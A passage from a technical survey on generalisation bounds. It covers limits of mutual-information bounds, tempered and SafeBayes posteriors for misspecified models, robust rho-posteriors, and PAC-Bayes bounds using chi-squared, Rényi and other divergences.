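Convex optimisation is a harder case. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, uses the squared distance ‖w − z‖² as the loss, where each observation z is a vector of d coordinates equal to ±1/√d, and each coordinate has its own unknown bias. The best w is the mean of the distribution. The sample mean has an expected loss at most 1/n above the minimum in any dimension, so 100 observations bring the excess loss below 0.01 even with a billion coordinates. But an accurate w must be correlated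 with the data in a sizeable share of the coordinates. A lemma from research on attacks against private data makes this precise: any estimate of a random bias that does better than a guess must be correlated with the observations behind it. Each correlation implies some mutual information, and the contributions add up over the coordinates. If the excess loss is at most ε, the information is at least of order

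$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5 n^6},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For fixed n and ε it grows in proportion to d, and so the bound eventually exceeds any value. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, however. The theorem settles how the information grows, but it gives no useful lower limit at realistic dimensions.

Livni asked whether conditioning could help here too, as it does for thresholds. In particular, he asked whether any algorithm could have a CMI below order √n and still reach the optimal excess loss (the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum), which is of order n^(−1/2). An algorithm that uses only √n of its observations has a CMI of at most order √n, but its excess loss is of order n^(−1/4). In 2024 Idan Attias, Dziugaite, Mahdi Haghifam, Livni and Daniel Roy showed that no algorithm can do this for general convex problems, because an excess loss of ε requires a CMI of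 at least order 1/ε². At the optimal rate, the CMI is therefore at least of order n, so the CMI bound does not shrink as n grows.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, had already shown this for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the empirical loss. Each observation in their construction is a string of fair random bits, long enough that some coordinates are zero in every observation of the data set. One term of the loss moves w by a small, visible amount in these coordinates, and a penalty keeps the other coordinates of w near zero. Anyone who sees the final w can therefore list the coordinates that are zero throughout the data set.

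For n = 10 there are 153,600 coordinates, and about 150 of them are zero in all ten observations. An unused observation has zeros in all 150 places with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. One can thus tell from the list which member of each pair was in the data set, so the CMI is of order n, while the true gap is only of order 1/√n. A classical stability argument, which bounds how much replacing one observation can change the loss, gives the correct order.

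Adding normal noise to w is the usual way to reduce the information, and Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for digit recognition rely on it. Haghifam and colleagues prove that this method fails here at every noise level. Noise weak enough to leave the loss unchanged does not hide the all-zero coordinates, and stronger noise changes the loss by an amount that does not vanish as n grows. PAC-Bayes bounds, both ordinary and conditional, and bounds based on the CMI of the losses also fail for the same construction. These are worst-case results, but noisy versions of gradient descent have given informative bounds for some neural networks.

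Information about single observations, which gave the tightest bounds in the running example, has a different weakness. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, prove that it cannot limit the size of the gap on individual data sets, only its average. In their example the observations are random strings of bits, and the output is a partition of all possible strings into groups of n:

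1. The algorithm picks a partition at random among those that contain the data set as one group.
2. The loss on a string is 1 if the total number of ones in its group is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Every string belongs to some group, so by symmetry the partition is independent of each single observation, and the single-observation information is zero. However, all n observations are in the same group and have the same loss, so the empirical loss is either 0 or 1, while the expected loss is close to ½. The gap between the two averages to zero, but with probability at least one half the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by at least ¼. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore cannot depend on single observations alone, whatever divergence it uses.

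Using pairs of observations solves this problem. Two observations from the data set always share a group, which is very unlikely for two unrelated strings, so the partition contains information about pairs. Harutyunyan and colleagues use this information to bound the squared gap, and from these bounds they derive PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds, although the latter are not tight.

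## Misspecified models and tempered posteriors, from 2012

The generalisation bounds so far do not require the model to be true. They bound a loss the analyst chooses, and the posterior serves only to find parameters with a small loss. A statistician who reports a posterior interval for θ makes a stronger claim, because the width of the interval should show the uncertainty about the true value of θ. If no value of θ is true, it is unclear what the interval should contain.

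### The closest parameter and the width of the posterior

Let G be the distribution that produced the data and p_θ the density that the model assigns to one observation. As n grows, the average log-likelihood ratio between two parameters tends to the difference between their KL divergences from G:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\theta'}(x_i)} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(G\|p_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(G\|p_\theta).$$

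The posterior exponentiates n times the left side, so under regularity conditions its mass concentrates around the parameter θ* that minimises KL(G‖p_θ), called the pseudo-true parameter. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk.

For large n, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹/n, where H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at θ*. The posterior's centre varies across data sets with covariance H⁻¹MH⁻¹/n, where M is the covariance of the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood. If the model is true, H equals M and the two covariances agree. If it is false, they generally differ, and the proportion of data sets whose 95% posterior interval contains θ* is then no longer 95%.

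Suppose G is N(0, 4) and the model is N(θ, 1). Then KL(G‖p_θ) = 0.807 + θ²/2. The KL divergence is smallest at θ = 0, the true mean, where it is still 0.807 nats. Here H = 1 and M = 4, so the posterior variance is about 1/n, while the posterior's centre has a sampling variance of about 4/n. Tempering the likelihood by raising it to the power η changes the posterior variance to about 1/(ηn), and η = ¼ makes it match the sampling variance. The table gives the figures for n = 100 and the prior N(0, 1).

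| Power η | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation of the posterior mean over data sets | 95% intervals that contain the true mean | Average KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.198 | 68% | 1.83 |
| 1/2 | 0.140 | 0.196 | 84% | 1.49 |
| 1/4 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 95% | 1.17 |
| 1/8 | 0.272 | 0.185 | 99.6% | 0.86 |

Raising the likelihood to a power η hardly moves the centre of the posterior. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a wide range of models with a fixed number of parameters. For large n, the tempered posterior is normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, with the usual variance divided by η, as if the sample had ηn observations.

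With several parameters, one power is generally not enough. If an analyst models two measured quantities with variance 1 each, but their true variances are 4 and 1, the first needs η = ¼ and the second η = 1. Using ¼ for both makes the second interval twice as wide as necessary. Jewson describes methods that instead adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood in each direction.

The posterior can also strongly favour one parameter value over another that is equally good. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a model that allows a coin only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, with equal prior weight. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. The posterior odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 100 tosses these numbers differ by at least 10 with probability 0.37,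 and the odds then favour one value by at least a million to one. With η = ¼ a difference of 10 gives odds of only 32 to one, but these odds also grow with n.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

In these examples the posterior at least settles on parameters as good as any in the model, but Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found an ordinary regression problem in which it fails to do so at practical sample sizes.

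The model predicts Y from the first p of a long list of covariates, with normal noise of the same variance everywhere. The prior covers every p from 0 to a maximum of 50 or 100, with normal priors on the coefficients. The authors drew the data in two ways:

1. In the correct-model experiment, the covariates are independent standard normal variables and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise of variance 1/40.
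2. In the wrong-model experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each point. Half the points have every covariate and Y equal to exactly zero. The others follow the first recipe with noise of variance 1/20, so that the average noise variance is still 1/40.

The best member of the model is the same in both cases, with four covariates, the correct coefficients and variance 1/40. The model's only false assumption is that the noise is equally strong at every point. The extra points lie exactly on the true regression line, so they are not outliers.

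The results are averages over 30 runs. When the model was correct, ordinary Bayes did very well, whatever the maximum p. When the model was wrong, it favoured models with far too many covariates, and its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best predictor until about n = 100. It also underestimated its own error. Recovery took longer with 100 candidate covariates than with 50. This suggests that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many candidates, but the experiments do not prove it.

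This happens because the posterior predicts with an average of many densities, which may be closer to G than any single density in the model. In the coin example, an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 is exactly a fair coin, while each alone is 0.22 nats away. In the regression, mixing many badly fitting curves gives a forecast that is very precise at zero and vague elsewhere. This suits data of this sort, so the mixture has a high likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression, since a code based on the mixture describes the data in fewer bits than a code based on the best single member.

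Tempering fixed most of the problem. With polynomials of one variable and 100 data points, raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 gave good predictions. In the main experiments, the tempered posterior needed about twice as many data points to reach a given error as were needed when the model was correct. This is the best one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, tempering did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

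The authors acknowledge that they designed these data to cause trouble. The same problems appear on a smaller scale when the easy points have a small variance of their own. One standard prior protected ordinary Bayes until the authors raised the share of easy points. But common alternatives such as AIC and BIC also had severe problems with these data, so the difficulty is not limited to Bayesian methods.

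### How small the power must be

The theory behind the repair rests on a condition. For every θ in the model,

$$E_G\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(X)}{p_{\theta^*}(X)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1.$$

If the model is true, this holds at η = 1, because the left side is then the integral of p_θ. If the model is false, the average at η = 1 may exceed 1, and some wrong parameters then look better than θ* too often. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that if η is small enough, multiplying G's density g by the bracketed ratio raised to η gives a density with total mass at most 1 for each θ. At θ = θ*, this density is g itself. Ordinary Bayes with these densities produces exactly the tempered posterior, since g cancels. The tempered posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior for a model that contains the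 truth, and the convergence theorems for correct models apply to it.

In the N(0, 4) example the average equals exp(2η²θ² − ηθ²/2), which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ ¼. At η = ¼ the new densities are those of N(θ, 4), so tempering amounts to using the right variance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the ordinary posterior also gathers around 0, though with the wrong width. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) calls the requirement the central condition and reports real data sets on which tempering substantially improved on ordinary Bayes.

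The largest valid η depends on G, which the analyst does not know. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm, which he proposed in 2012, estimates a good value from the data:

1. List candidate powers, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
3. Record the average of −ln p_θ(x_i) over that posterior, and add up these losses.
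4. Choose the power with the smallest total.

The third step matters because it records the average of −ln p_θ over the posterior. In expectation, this average can't fall below the loss of θ*, so it is small only if the posterior puts its mass on parameters that are themselves good. The natural Bayesian way to choose η is to maximise the evidence, which amounts to recording −ln of the average density instead. That criterion favours values of η that produce hypercompression, and in the experiments it led to powers close to 1.

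SafeBayes is therefore designed to find good parameters, not correct intervals. In the N(0, 4) example, its total exceeds that of θ* by about ½(4 + 1/η) ln n on average for large n. Among powers up to 1, this excess is smallest at η = 1, so with enough data SafeBayes will tend to leave the power at 1 and the intervals at half their proper width.

### A bound for tempered posteriors

Tempering has theoretical advantages even for a true model. Suppose that the data come from p_θ₀ and that 0 < η < 1. Let r(θ) be the average over the data of ln(p_θ₀(x_i)/p_θ(x_i)), which measures how much worse θ fits than θ₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over the parameter satisfies

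$$E_Q\big[D_\eta(p_\theta\|p_{\theta_0})\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\eta}\left\{\eta\,E_Q[r] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right\}.$$

Anirban Bhattacharya, Debdeep Pati and Yun Yang proved the inequality for the tempered posterior, and Alquier and Ridgway extended it to all Q at once. The left side is a Rényi divergence between distributions of one observation, so it measures how much predictions under θ and θ₀ differ. The KL term still compares distributions over the parameter.

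The proof follows the PAC-Bayes pattern.

1. Fix θ. For independent data, the average of $e^{-\eta n r(\theta)}$ over data sets is the n-th power of $\int p_\theta^{\eta}\,p_{\theta_0}^{1-\eta}$. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, this equals $e^{-n(1-\eta)D_\eta}$. The average of $e^{-\eta n r + n(1-\eta)D_\eta}$ is therefore exactly 1.
2. Average over the prior and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of that exponential is at most 1/δ.
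3. Apply the variational inequality with φ(θ) = −ηn r(θ) + n(1 − η)D_η, and rearrange.

This is Zhang's inequality with the log-likelihood ratio as the loss. His quantity M_β becomes (1 − η)/η times the Rényi divergence. The log-likelihood ratio may be unbounded, but the first step needs no assumption about its tails, because $\int p_\theta^{\eta}\,p_{\theta_0}^{1-\eta}$ never exceeds 1.

The argument gives nothing at η = 1, because the average likelihood ratio is then 1 for every θ, however far from the truth, and the divergence term vanishes from the exponent. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means one unit apart, the tempered ratio at η = ½ averages e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, after 100 observations. Ordinary likelihood ratios have mean 1 because of rare data sets that the wrong parameter fits much better than the true one. A rich model may contain so many wrong parameters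 that some of them fit well on most data sets. Theorems for ordinary posteriors exclude this with extra conditions, such as requiring that statistical tests can separate the truth from distant parameters. Raising the ratio to a power below one reduces the influence of the rare data sets, so a condition on the prior is enough.

The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η), so it grows without limit as η approaches 1. For unit-variance normals whose means are a distance d apart, D_η is ηd²/2. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, a KL term of 5 nats and a posterior that fits as well as the truth, the bound on the average of d² is 0.064 at η = ½, 0.18 at η = 0.9 and 1.6 at η = 0.99. This growth comes from the proof, which gives no bound on the distance at η = 1. The posterior at η = 0.99 is almost identical to the ordinary one, which converges well here.

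For a fixed η, the tempered posterior Q_η minimises the right side of the bound. Averaging over data sets gives the oracle inequality

$$E_{\text{data}}E_{Q_\eta}\big[D_\eta(p_\theta\|p_{\theta_0})\big] \le \inf_Q\left\{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}E_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\|p_\theta)\big] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n(1-\eta)}\right\},$$

which also holds if both Q_η and the infimum are restricted to a tractable family. A convenient Q is the prior restricted to parameters near θ₀, whose KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of that region. Take the prior N(0, 1), a true mean of 1, unit-variance data, n = 1,000 and η = ½. Parameters within 0.1 of the truth have prior probability 0.048, which costs 3.03 nats, and their KL divergence from the truth is at most 0.005. The right side is then at most 0.011, so the average squared distance from the true mean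 is at most 0.044. The actual value is about 0.003.

The first step of the proof uses independence only to write the average as an n-th power. Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Variational Tempered Posteriors for Markov Models*, get the same inequality for dependent data by keeping the divergence between the joint distributions of the whole sequence. Turning it into a convergence rate requires that the variance of the total log-likelihood ratio grow no faster than n. They prove this for Markov chains whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough.

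### The same bound for a false model

Alquier and Ridgway observe that the inequality does not need the true distribution to belong to the model. One can put G in place of p_θ₀ and allow only model parameters in Q. Suppose some Q satisfies KL(Q‖P) ≤ nε_n and has an average KL divergence from G at most ε_n above the minimum. Then

$$E_{\text{data}}E_{Q_\eta}\big[D_\eta(p_\theta\|G)\big] \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(G\|p_{\theta^*}) + \frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\,\varepsilon_n.$$

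The first term is the error from using a false model, and the second is the error from learning with finite data, which vanishes as data accumulate. The inequality's weakness is that it measures error by a Rényi divergence on the left side and by KL on the right. Dividing by η/(1 − η) makes the two sides easier to compare, because the left side becomes the Rényi divergence of order 1 − η from G to p_θ. That divergence is at most KL(G‖p_θ) and often much smaller, so the inequality does not rule out parameters that are worse than θ*.

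The N(0, 4) example shows how far a posterior can be from the best parameter and still satisfy the inequality. At η = ½ the left side is the posterior average of 0.223 + θ²/10, and with unlimited data the right side is 0.807. A posterior concentrated at θ = 2.4 would satisfy the inequality, although the best parameter is 0. At η = ¼ the largest such θ falls to about 1.3, and it tends to 0 as η does. But the rescaled learning term is (1 + η)ε_n/η, which grows as η shrinks. The inequality is most useful when the model is nearly right. Alquier and Ridgway apply it to density estimation with flexible models, where KL(G‖p_θ*) shrinks with n and the bound gives the best possible rate.

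A sharper statement is available when the SafeBayes condition holds with room to spare. In the example one can compare every θ with θ* = 0 instead of with G. The same three steps then give, for η below ¼,

$$E_Q[\theta^2] \le \frac{2}{\eta(1-4\eta)}\left\{\eta\,E_Q[r] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right\},$$

where r now measures the fit relative to θ*. For the tempered posterior the right side tends to zero as n grows, so the mass must gather at the best parameter. The constant now becomes infinite at η = ¼ instead of at 1. A false model thus lowers the power at which this method of proof breaks down.

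### Choosing the power, and what it cannot repair

Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, argue that Bayes' rule cannot choose η, because the data carry no direct information about it. It is a tuning parameter and describes nothing about the world. This is easy to see for Gibbs posteriors built on an arbitrary loss, since doubling the loss has the same effect on the posterior as doubling η but leaves the best parameter unchanged.

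They propose tuning η for coverage. The analyst resamples the data many times, computes the posterior interval from each sample, and adjusts η until about 95% of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data. In the N(0, 4) example this gives an η near ¼. Other methods choose η to match the information expected from an experiment under the model, or the spread of a bootstrap distribution. All these methods choose η based on the width of the posterior, whereas SafeBayes uses the posterior's predictions.

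Experiments have given conflicting results on how much η affects predictions. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested several methods of choosing η on linear regressions with dependent or non-normal errors. The choice of method changed the spread of the posterior but hardly affected the mean squared error of its centre. Grünwald and van Ommen found large differences in prediction error. The strength of the prior can account for the difference. In a regression with a fixed set of covariates, tempering gives the same posterior mean as ordinary Bayes with the prior variance multiplied by η, so a small η pulls the coefficients towards zero. This shrinkage matters with 50 coefficients and 100 observations, but has little effect with a few coefficients and plenty of data.

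Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, prove that with a fixed number of parameters and any fixed η, the mean of the tempered posterior behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate for large n. The tempered posterior mean therefore shares that estimate's sensitivity to outliers. Suppose that 99% of observations come from N(0, 1) and the other 1% lie near 1,000, perhaps because of a recording error. Under the model N(θ, 1), the parameter closest in KL is the overall mean, about 10. The tempered posterior concentrates there for every fixed η, though almost no observation is near 10.

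Avella Medina and colleagues make a case for tempering on other grounds. They ask how far the reported posterior is from the one that a correct likelihood would have given. In a simple one-parameter version, the correct posterior is N(a, 1/n) and the tempered one N(b, 1/(ηn)), which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{correct}\|\text{tempered}) = \tfrac12\big\{\eta - 1 - \ln\eta + \eta\,n(a-b)^2\big\}.$$

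If the model is wrong only with a small probability ε/n, then n(a − b)² becomes ε(a − b)² on average. If c is this average, the best power is 1/(1 + c), which is always below 1. The divergence is then ½ ln(1 + c), compared with c/2 for the ordinary posterior. With c = 9, the best power is 0.1 and the divergence falls from 4.5 to 1.15 nats. Their main result is that the divergence grows logarithmically in c instead of linearly.

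The best power depends on the direction of the divergence, however. With the arguments swapped, the average divergence is ½(1/η − 1 + ln η + c), and the best power is 1. The direction they use penalises a reported posterior that gives almost no probability to the right answer, which is sensible for an interval. But widening the interval does not move its centre from b to a. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, likewise state that false models cause some problems that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can fix.

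### Replacing the likelihood with a bounded comparison

Outliers have so much influence because KL(G‖p_θ) is infinite if p_θ is zero anywhere that G puts mass. In an example from Lucien Birgé, the model is uniform between 0 and θ. The data are uniform between 0 and 0.1, except that each of the n observations has probability 2/n of falling between 0.1 and 0.9 instead. On average only two observations exceed 0.1, so θ = 0.1 describes the data very well. But if even one does, which happens in about 86% of samples, the likelihood of θ = 0.1 is zero. Tempering cannot help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

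The squared Hellinger distance, $H^2(G,p_\theta) = \frac12\int(\sqrt{g}-\sqrt{p_\theta})^2$, lies between 0 and 1 and penalizes such cases less. In Birgé's example it is below 5/(4n) at θ = 0.1 once n is at least 4. The maximum likelihood estimate does not converge, and in large samples its expected squared distance from G stays above 0.38. In the example with outliers near 1,000, the squared distance is 0.005 at θ = 0 and almost 1 at θ = 10, the parameter closest in KL.

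Yannick Baraud and Birgé used this distance in 2020 to build the ρ-posterior, which judges a parameter by comparing it with its competitors. To compare θ with θ′, one replaces the logarithm of each likelihood ratio with a bounded function:

$$T(\theta,\theta') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\!\left(\frac{p_{\theta'}(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \frac{\sqrt{x}-1}{\sqrt{x}+1}.$$

Near x = 1, 4ψ(x) is almost equal to ln x, so ordinary observations count much as they do in the likelihood. But ψ stays between −1 and 1, so an observation that favours θ′ by 100 nats adds 100 to the log-likelihood ratio and less than 1 to the sum of the ψ values. The ρ-posterior scores θ by its worst result, the largest T(θ, θ′) over all competitors θ′. The ρ-posterior has strong theoretical guarantees, but computing it requires a search over the whole parameter space for every θ.

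Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, replace the largest value with a smooth version,

$$\Lambda(\theta) = \frac1\lambda\ln E_{\theta'\sim P}\big[e^{\lambda T(\theta,\theta')}\big] = \sup_{Q'}\Big\{E_{Q'}[T(\theta,\theta')] - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|P)}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

The second form is the variational formula. A competitor may be a whole distribution Q′, but it has to pay for its divergence from the prior, so an implausible parameter that happens to suit the data counts for less. The new posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\lambda\Lambda(\theta)}$ and minimises E_Q[Λ] + KL(Q‖P)/λ. It is a Gibbs posterior with Λ as the loss, so PAC-Bayes methods apply. With λ = n/8, this posterior, called Q̂ here, satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

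$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac1{12}E_{\hat Q}\big[H^2(G,p_\theta)\big] \le{}& \inf_Q\Big\{E_Q[\Lambda] + \frac{8\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n}\Big\} + \frac{8\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\\ &+ \inf_{Q'}\Big\{\tfrac{13}{3}E_{Q'}\big[H^2(G,p_{\theta'})\big] + \frac{16\,\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|P)}{n}\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

The information cost appears twice, once for the posterior and once for its competitors. Λ is also bounded above in terms of the Hellinger distance, so the final oracle inequality measures error in the same way on both sides, unlike the bound for tempered posteriors. If an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the data, the squared Hellinger distance between G and the original distribution is at most ε, wherever the adversary puts the new points, so the guarantee worsens by at most a constant times ε.

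The constants are large. If both KL terms are 5 nats and δ = 0.05, multiplying through by 12 makes the information and confidence terms about 1,700/n. At n = 1,000 this exceeds the largest possible squared Hellinger distance, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how the error scales. Khribch and Alquier got more encouraging results at practical sample sizes when they tested versions restricted to a tractable family on contaminated samples, regressions and real data. These versions resisted contamination about as well as expected from the theory and took about as much computation as ordinary variational inference.

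## Bounds that use other divergences, from 2014

Most of the guarantees so far use the KL divergence and require the average of an exponential under the reference distribution to be finite. In the running example, with prior N(0, 1) and posterior N(1, 0.04), the KL inequality bounded the posterior average of θ. It gives no bound on the posterior average of θ⁴, which is only 1.24, because the prior average of $e^{\lambda\theta^4}$ is infinite for every positive λ.

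No proof can bound the average of θ⁴ using the KL divergence alone. Suppose Q draws from N(T, 1) with probability 3.26/T² and from the prior otherwise. Its KL divergence from the prior is at most 1.63 nats for every T, but the average of θ⁴ is about 350 at T = 10 and grows roughly as T². A bound on the chi-squared divergence excludes such distributions, because this divergence averages the square of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. At T = 10 it is about 3 × 10⁴⁰, compared with 4.95 for the actual posterior.

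### Trading moments against density ratios

With w for the density ratio as before, the average of φ under Q is the average of wφ under P, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_Q[\varphi] = E_P[w\varphi] \le \sqrt{E_P[w^2]\,E_P[\varphi^2]} = \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,E_P[\varphi^2]}.$$

This requires only a finite second moment of φ. As w has mean 1 under P, one can subtract the means of both w and φ before applying the inequality, which gives the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality,

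$$\big|E_Q[\varphi]-E_P[\varphi]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(Q\|P)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\varphi)}.$$

Around 1950 its discoverers read it in the other direction, as a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator.

Hölder's inequality extends the method to other powers. For α > 1 and α′ = α/(α − 1),

$$E_Q[\varphi] \le \big(E_P[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\big(E_P[|\varphi|^{\alpha'}]\big)^{1/\alpha'}.$$

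As α increases, high density ratios add more to the first factor, and φ needs fewer finite moments. The bound requires a finite eleventh moment of φ at α = 1.1, but only a finite moment of order 4/3 at α = 4. As α goes to infinity, the first factor becomes the largest density ratio, 8.42 in the example, and φ needs only a finite mean.

| Upper limit on the posterior average | φ(θ) = θ | φ(θ) = θ⁴ |
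|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.81 | infinite |
| Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins | 2.22 | 24.8 |
| Hölder, α = 2 (Cauchy–Schwarz) | 2.44 | 25.0 |
| Hölder, α = 4 | 3.62 | 20.5 |
| True value | 1 | 1.24 |

The bounds for θ⁴ are finite but very loose, because they have to cover distributions that put a little mass far from zero, whereas the actual posterior is narrow.

Taking logarithms turns Hölder's inequality into a statement about the Rényi divergence, which Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*, use as their change of measure:

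$$\alpha'\ln E_Q[\varphi] \le D_\alpha(Q\|P) + \ln E_P[\varphi^{\alpha'}].$$

They state it for any measurable φ, but φ must be non-negative. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) includes this condition. The KL inequality is a limiting case. With φ = $e^{\psi/\alpha'}$, as α tends to 1, the left side tends to $E_Q[\psi]$ and the right side to KL(Q‖P) + ln $E_P[e^\psi]$.

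### A bound for every f-divergence

The same exchange holds for any f-divergence. Let f*(y), the convex conjugate of f, be the supremum of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. By this definition wφ ≤ f(w) + f*(φ) at every θ. Averaging under P gives $E_Q[\varphi] \le D_f(Q\|P) + E_P[f^*(\varphi)]$. Adding a constant c to φ raises its average under Q by exactly c, so the analyst can also choose the best constant:

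$$E_Q[\varphi] \le D_f(Q\|P) + \inf_c\big\{E_P[f^*(\varphi+c)] - c\big\}.$$

For KL, f*(y) is e^y − 1 and the best c is −ln $E_P[e^\varphi]$, which recovers the variational formula. If f is strictly convex, the infimum is the smallest term for which the bound holds for every Q. The condition on φ depends on how fast f* grows.

| Divergence | f(w) | f*(y) for large y | Condition on φ under P |
|---|---|---|---|
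| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | y + y²/4 | finite second moment |
| KL | w ln w − w + 1 | e^y − 1 | finite exponential moment |
| Total variation | \|w − 1\|/2 | infinite above ½ | bounded above |
| Reverse KL, KL(P‖Q) | −ln w | infinite from 0 | bounded above |

Total variation can be tiny while a small fraction of the mass moves arbitrarily far away, so it cannot bound the average of an unbounded function.

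Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, derived change-of-measure inequalities for several divergences. Their chi-squared version is $E_Q[\varphi] \le \chi^2 + E_P[\varphi] + \frac14\mathrm{Var}_P(\varphi)$. In the example with φ(θ) = θ it gives 5.20, but applying it to a multiple λφ and choosing the best λ gives the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins value of 2.22. Antoine Picard-Weibel and Benjamin Guedj (2022) included both the scale and the constant c, which made their bounds tighter but left parameters that can be hard to optimise.

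### PAC-Bayes bounds from a finite variance

Honorio and Jaakkola (2014), in *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers*, used the chi-squared divergence to study rules that label an observation by the sign of a weighted sum. The margin is this sum times the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the rule is right. If only the margin's mean and variance are known, and the mean is positive, the error rate can be as high as 1/(1 + F), where F is the squared mean divided by the variance. They bounded the difference between this worst-case rate computed from data and its true value, for all posteriors over rules simultaneously. Their proof requires the data to have a finite fourth moment.

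The argument works for any loss whose variance is at most σ² for every θ, and has two steps:

1. For a fixed θ, the average of (R(θ) − r(θ))² over data sets is at most σ²/n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of this square is at most σ²/(nδ).
2. For any such data set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with φ = |R − r| gives, for every Q,

$$\big|E_Q[R-r]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+\chi^2(Q\|P))}{n\delta}}.$$

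Bégin and colleagues replaced the second moment with other moments for 0–1 losses. Alquier and Guedj extended the approach in 2018 to what they called hostile data, meaning dependent or heavy-tailed observations. If m is the average of |R − r|^α′ over both the prior and the data sets, Hölder's inequality gives the margin

$$\big(E_P[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,(m/\delta)^{1/\alpha'}.$$

The data affect the margin only through m. For example, if the correlation between losses halves with each time step, the variance of their average is about three times what it would be for independent data, and the chi-squared margin grows by a factor of √3.

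Suppose the density ratio is the same as in the running example, but the analyst has 1,000 independent observations and a 0–1 loss. The table gives the margins at two confidence levels.

| Bound | Margin at δ = 0.05 | Margin at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment of R − r (chi-squared) | 0.172 | 1.22 |
| Fourth moment (α = 4/3) | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Eighth moment (α = 8/7) | 0.051 | 0.083 |
| KL, square-root form | 0.066 | 0.080 |

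The chi-squared margin is proportional to 1/√δ, so it becomes too large to be useful at high confidence. Bounds that use higher moments of the loss depend less strongly on δ, and a bounded loss has finite moments of every order. The analyst has to fix the order before seeing the data or take a union bound over several orders, which loosens the result.

Ohnishi and Honorio's sharper bound for losses with finite variance, which replaces 1 + χ² with √(1 + χ²), is false. Suppose there are 100 rules with a uniform prior, and each rule's loss is independently −1,000 (a gain) with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The variance is about 1. In 1,000 observations, at least one rule records a gain with probability 0.095. A posterior that puts all its mass on such a rule has 1 + χ² = 100, and its empirical loss is about 1 below its expected loss. At δ = 0.05 the claimed margin is 0.45, so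 the bound fails on about 9.5% of data sets, more than the 5% allowed. The margin with 1 + χ² is 1.41, which is large enough here.

The KL divergence in this example is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. With M rules and correspondingly rarer gains, the gap can grow like √M while the KL divergence is ln M. So a finite variance alone is not enough to bound the gap by a margin that grows like the square root of the KL divergence. The earlier KL bounds for heavy tails avoid this problem by assuming a non-negative loss.

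### Intervals for Monte Carlo estimates

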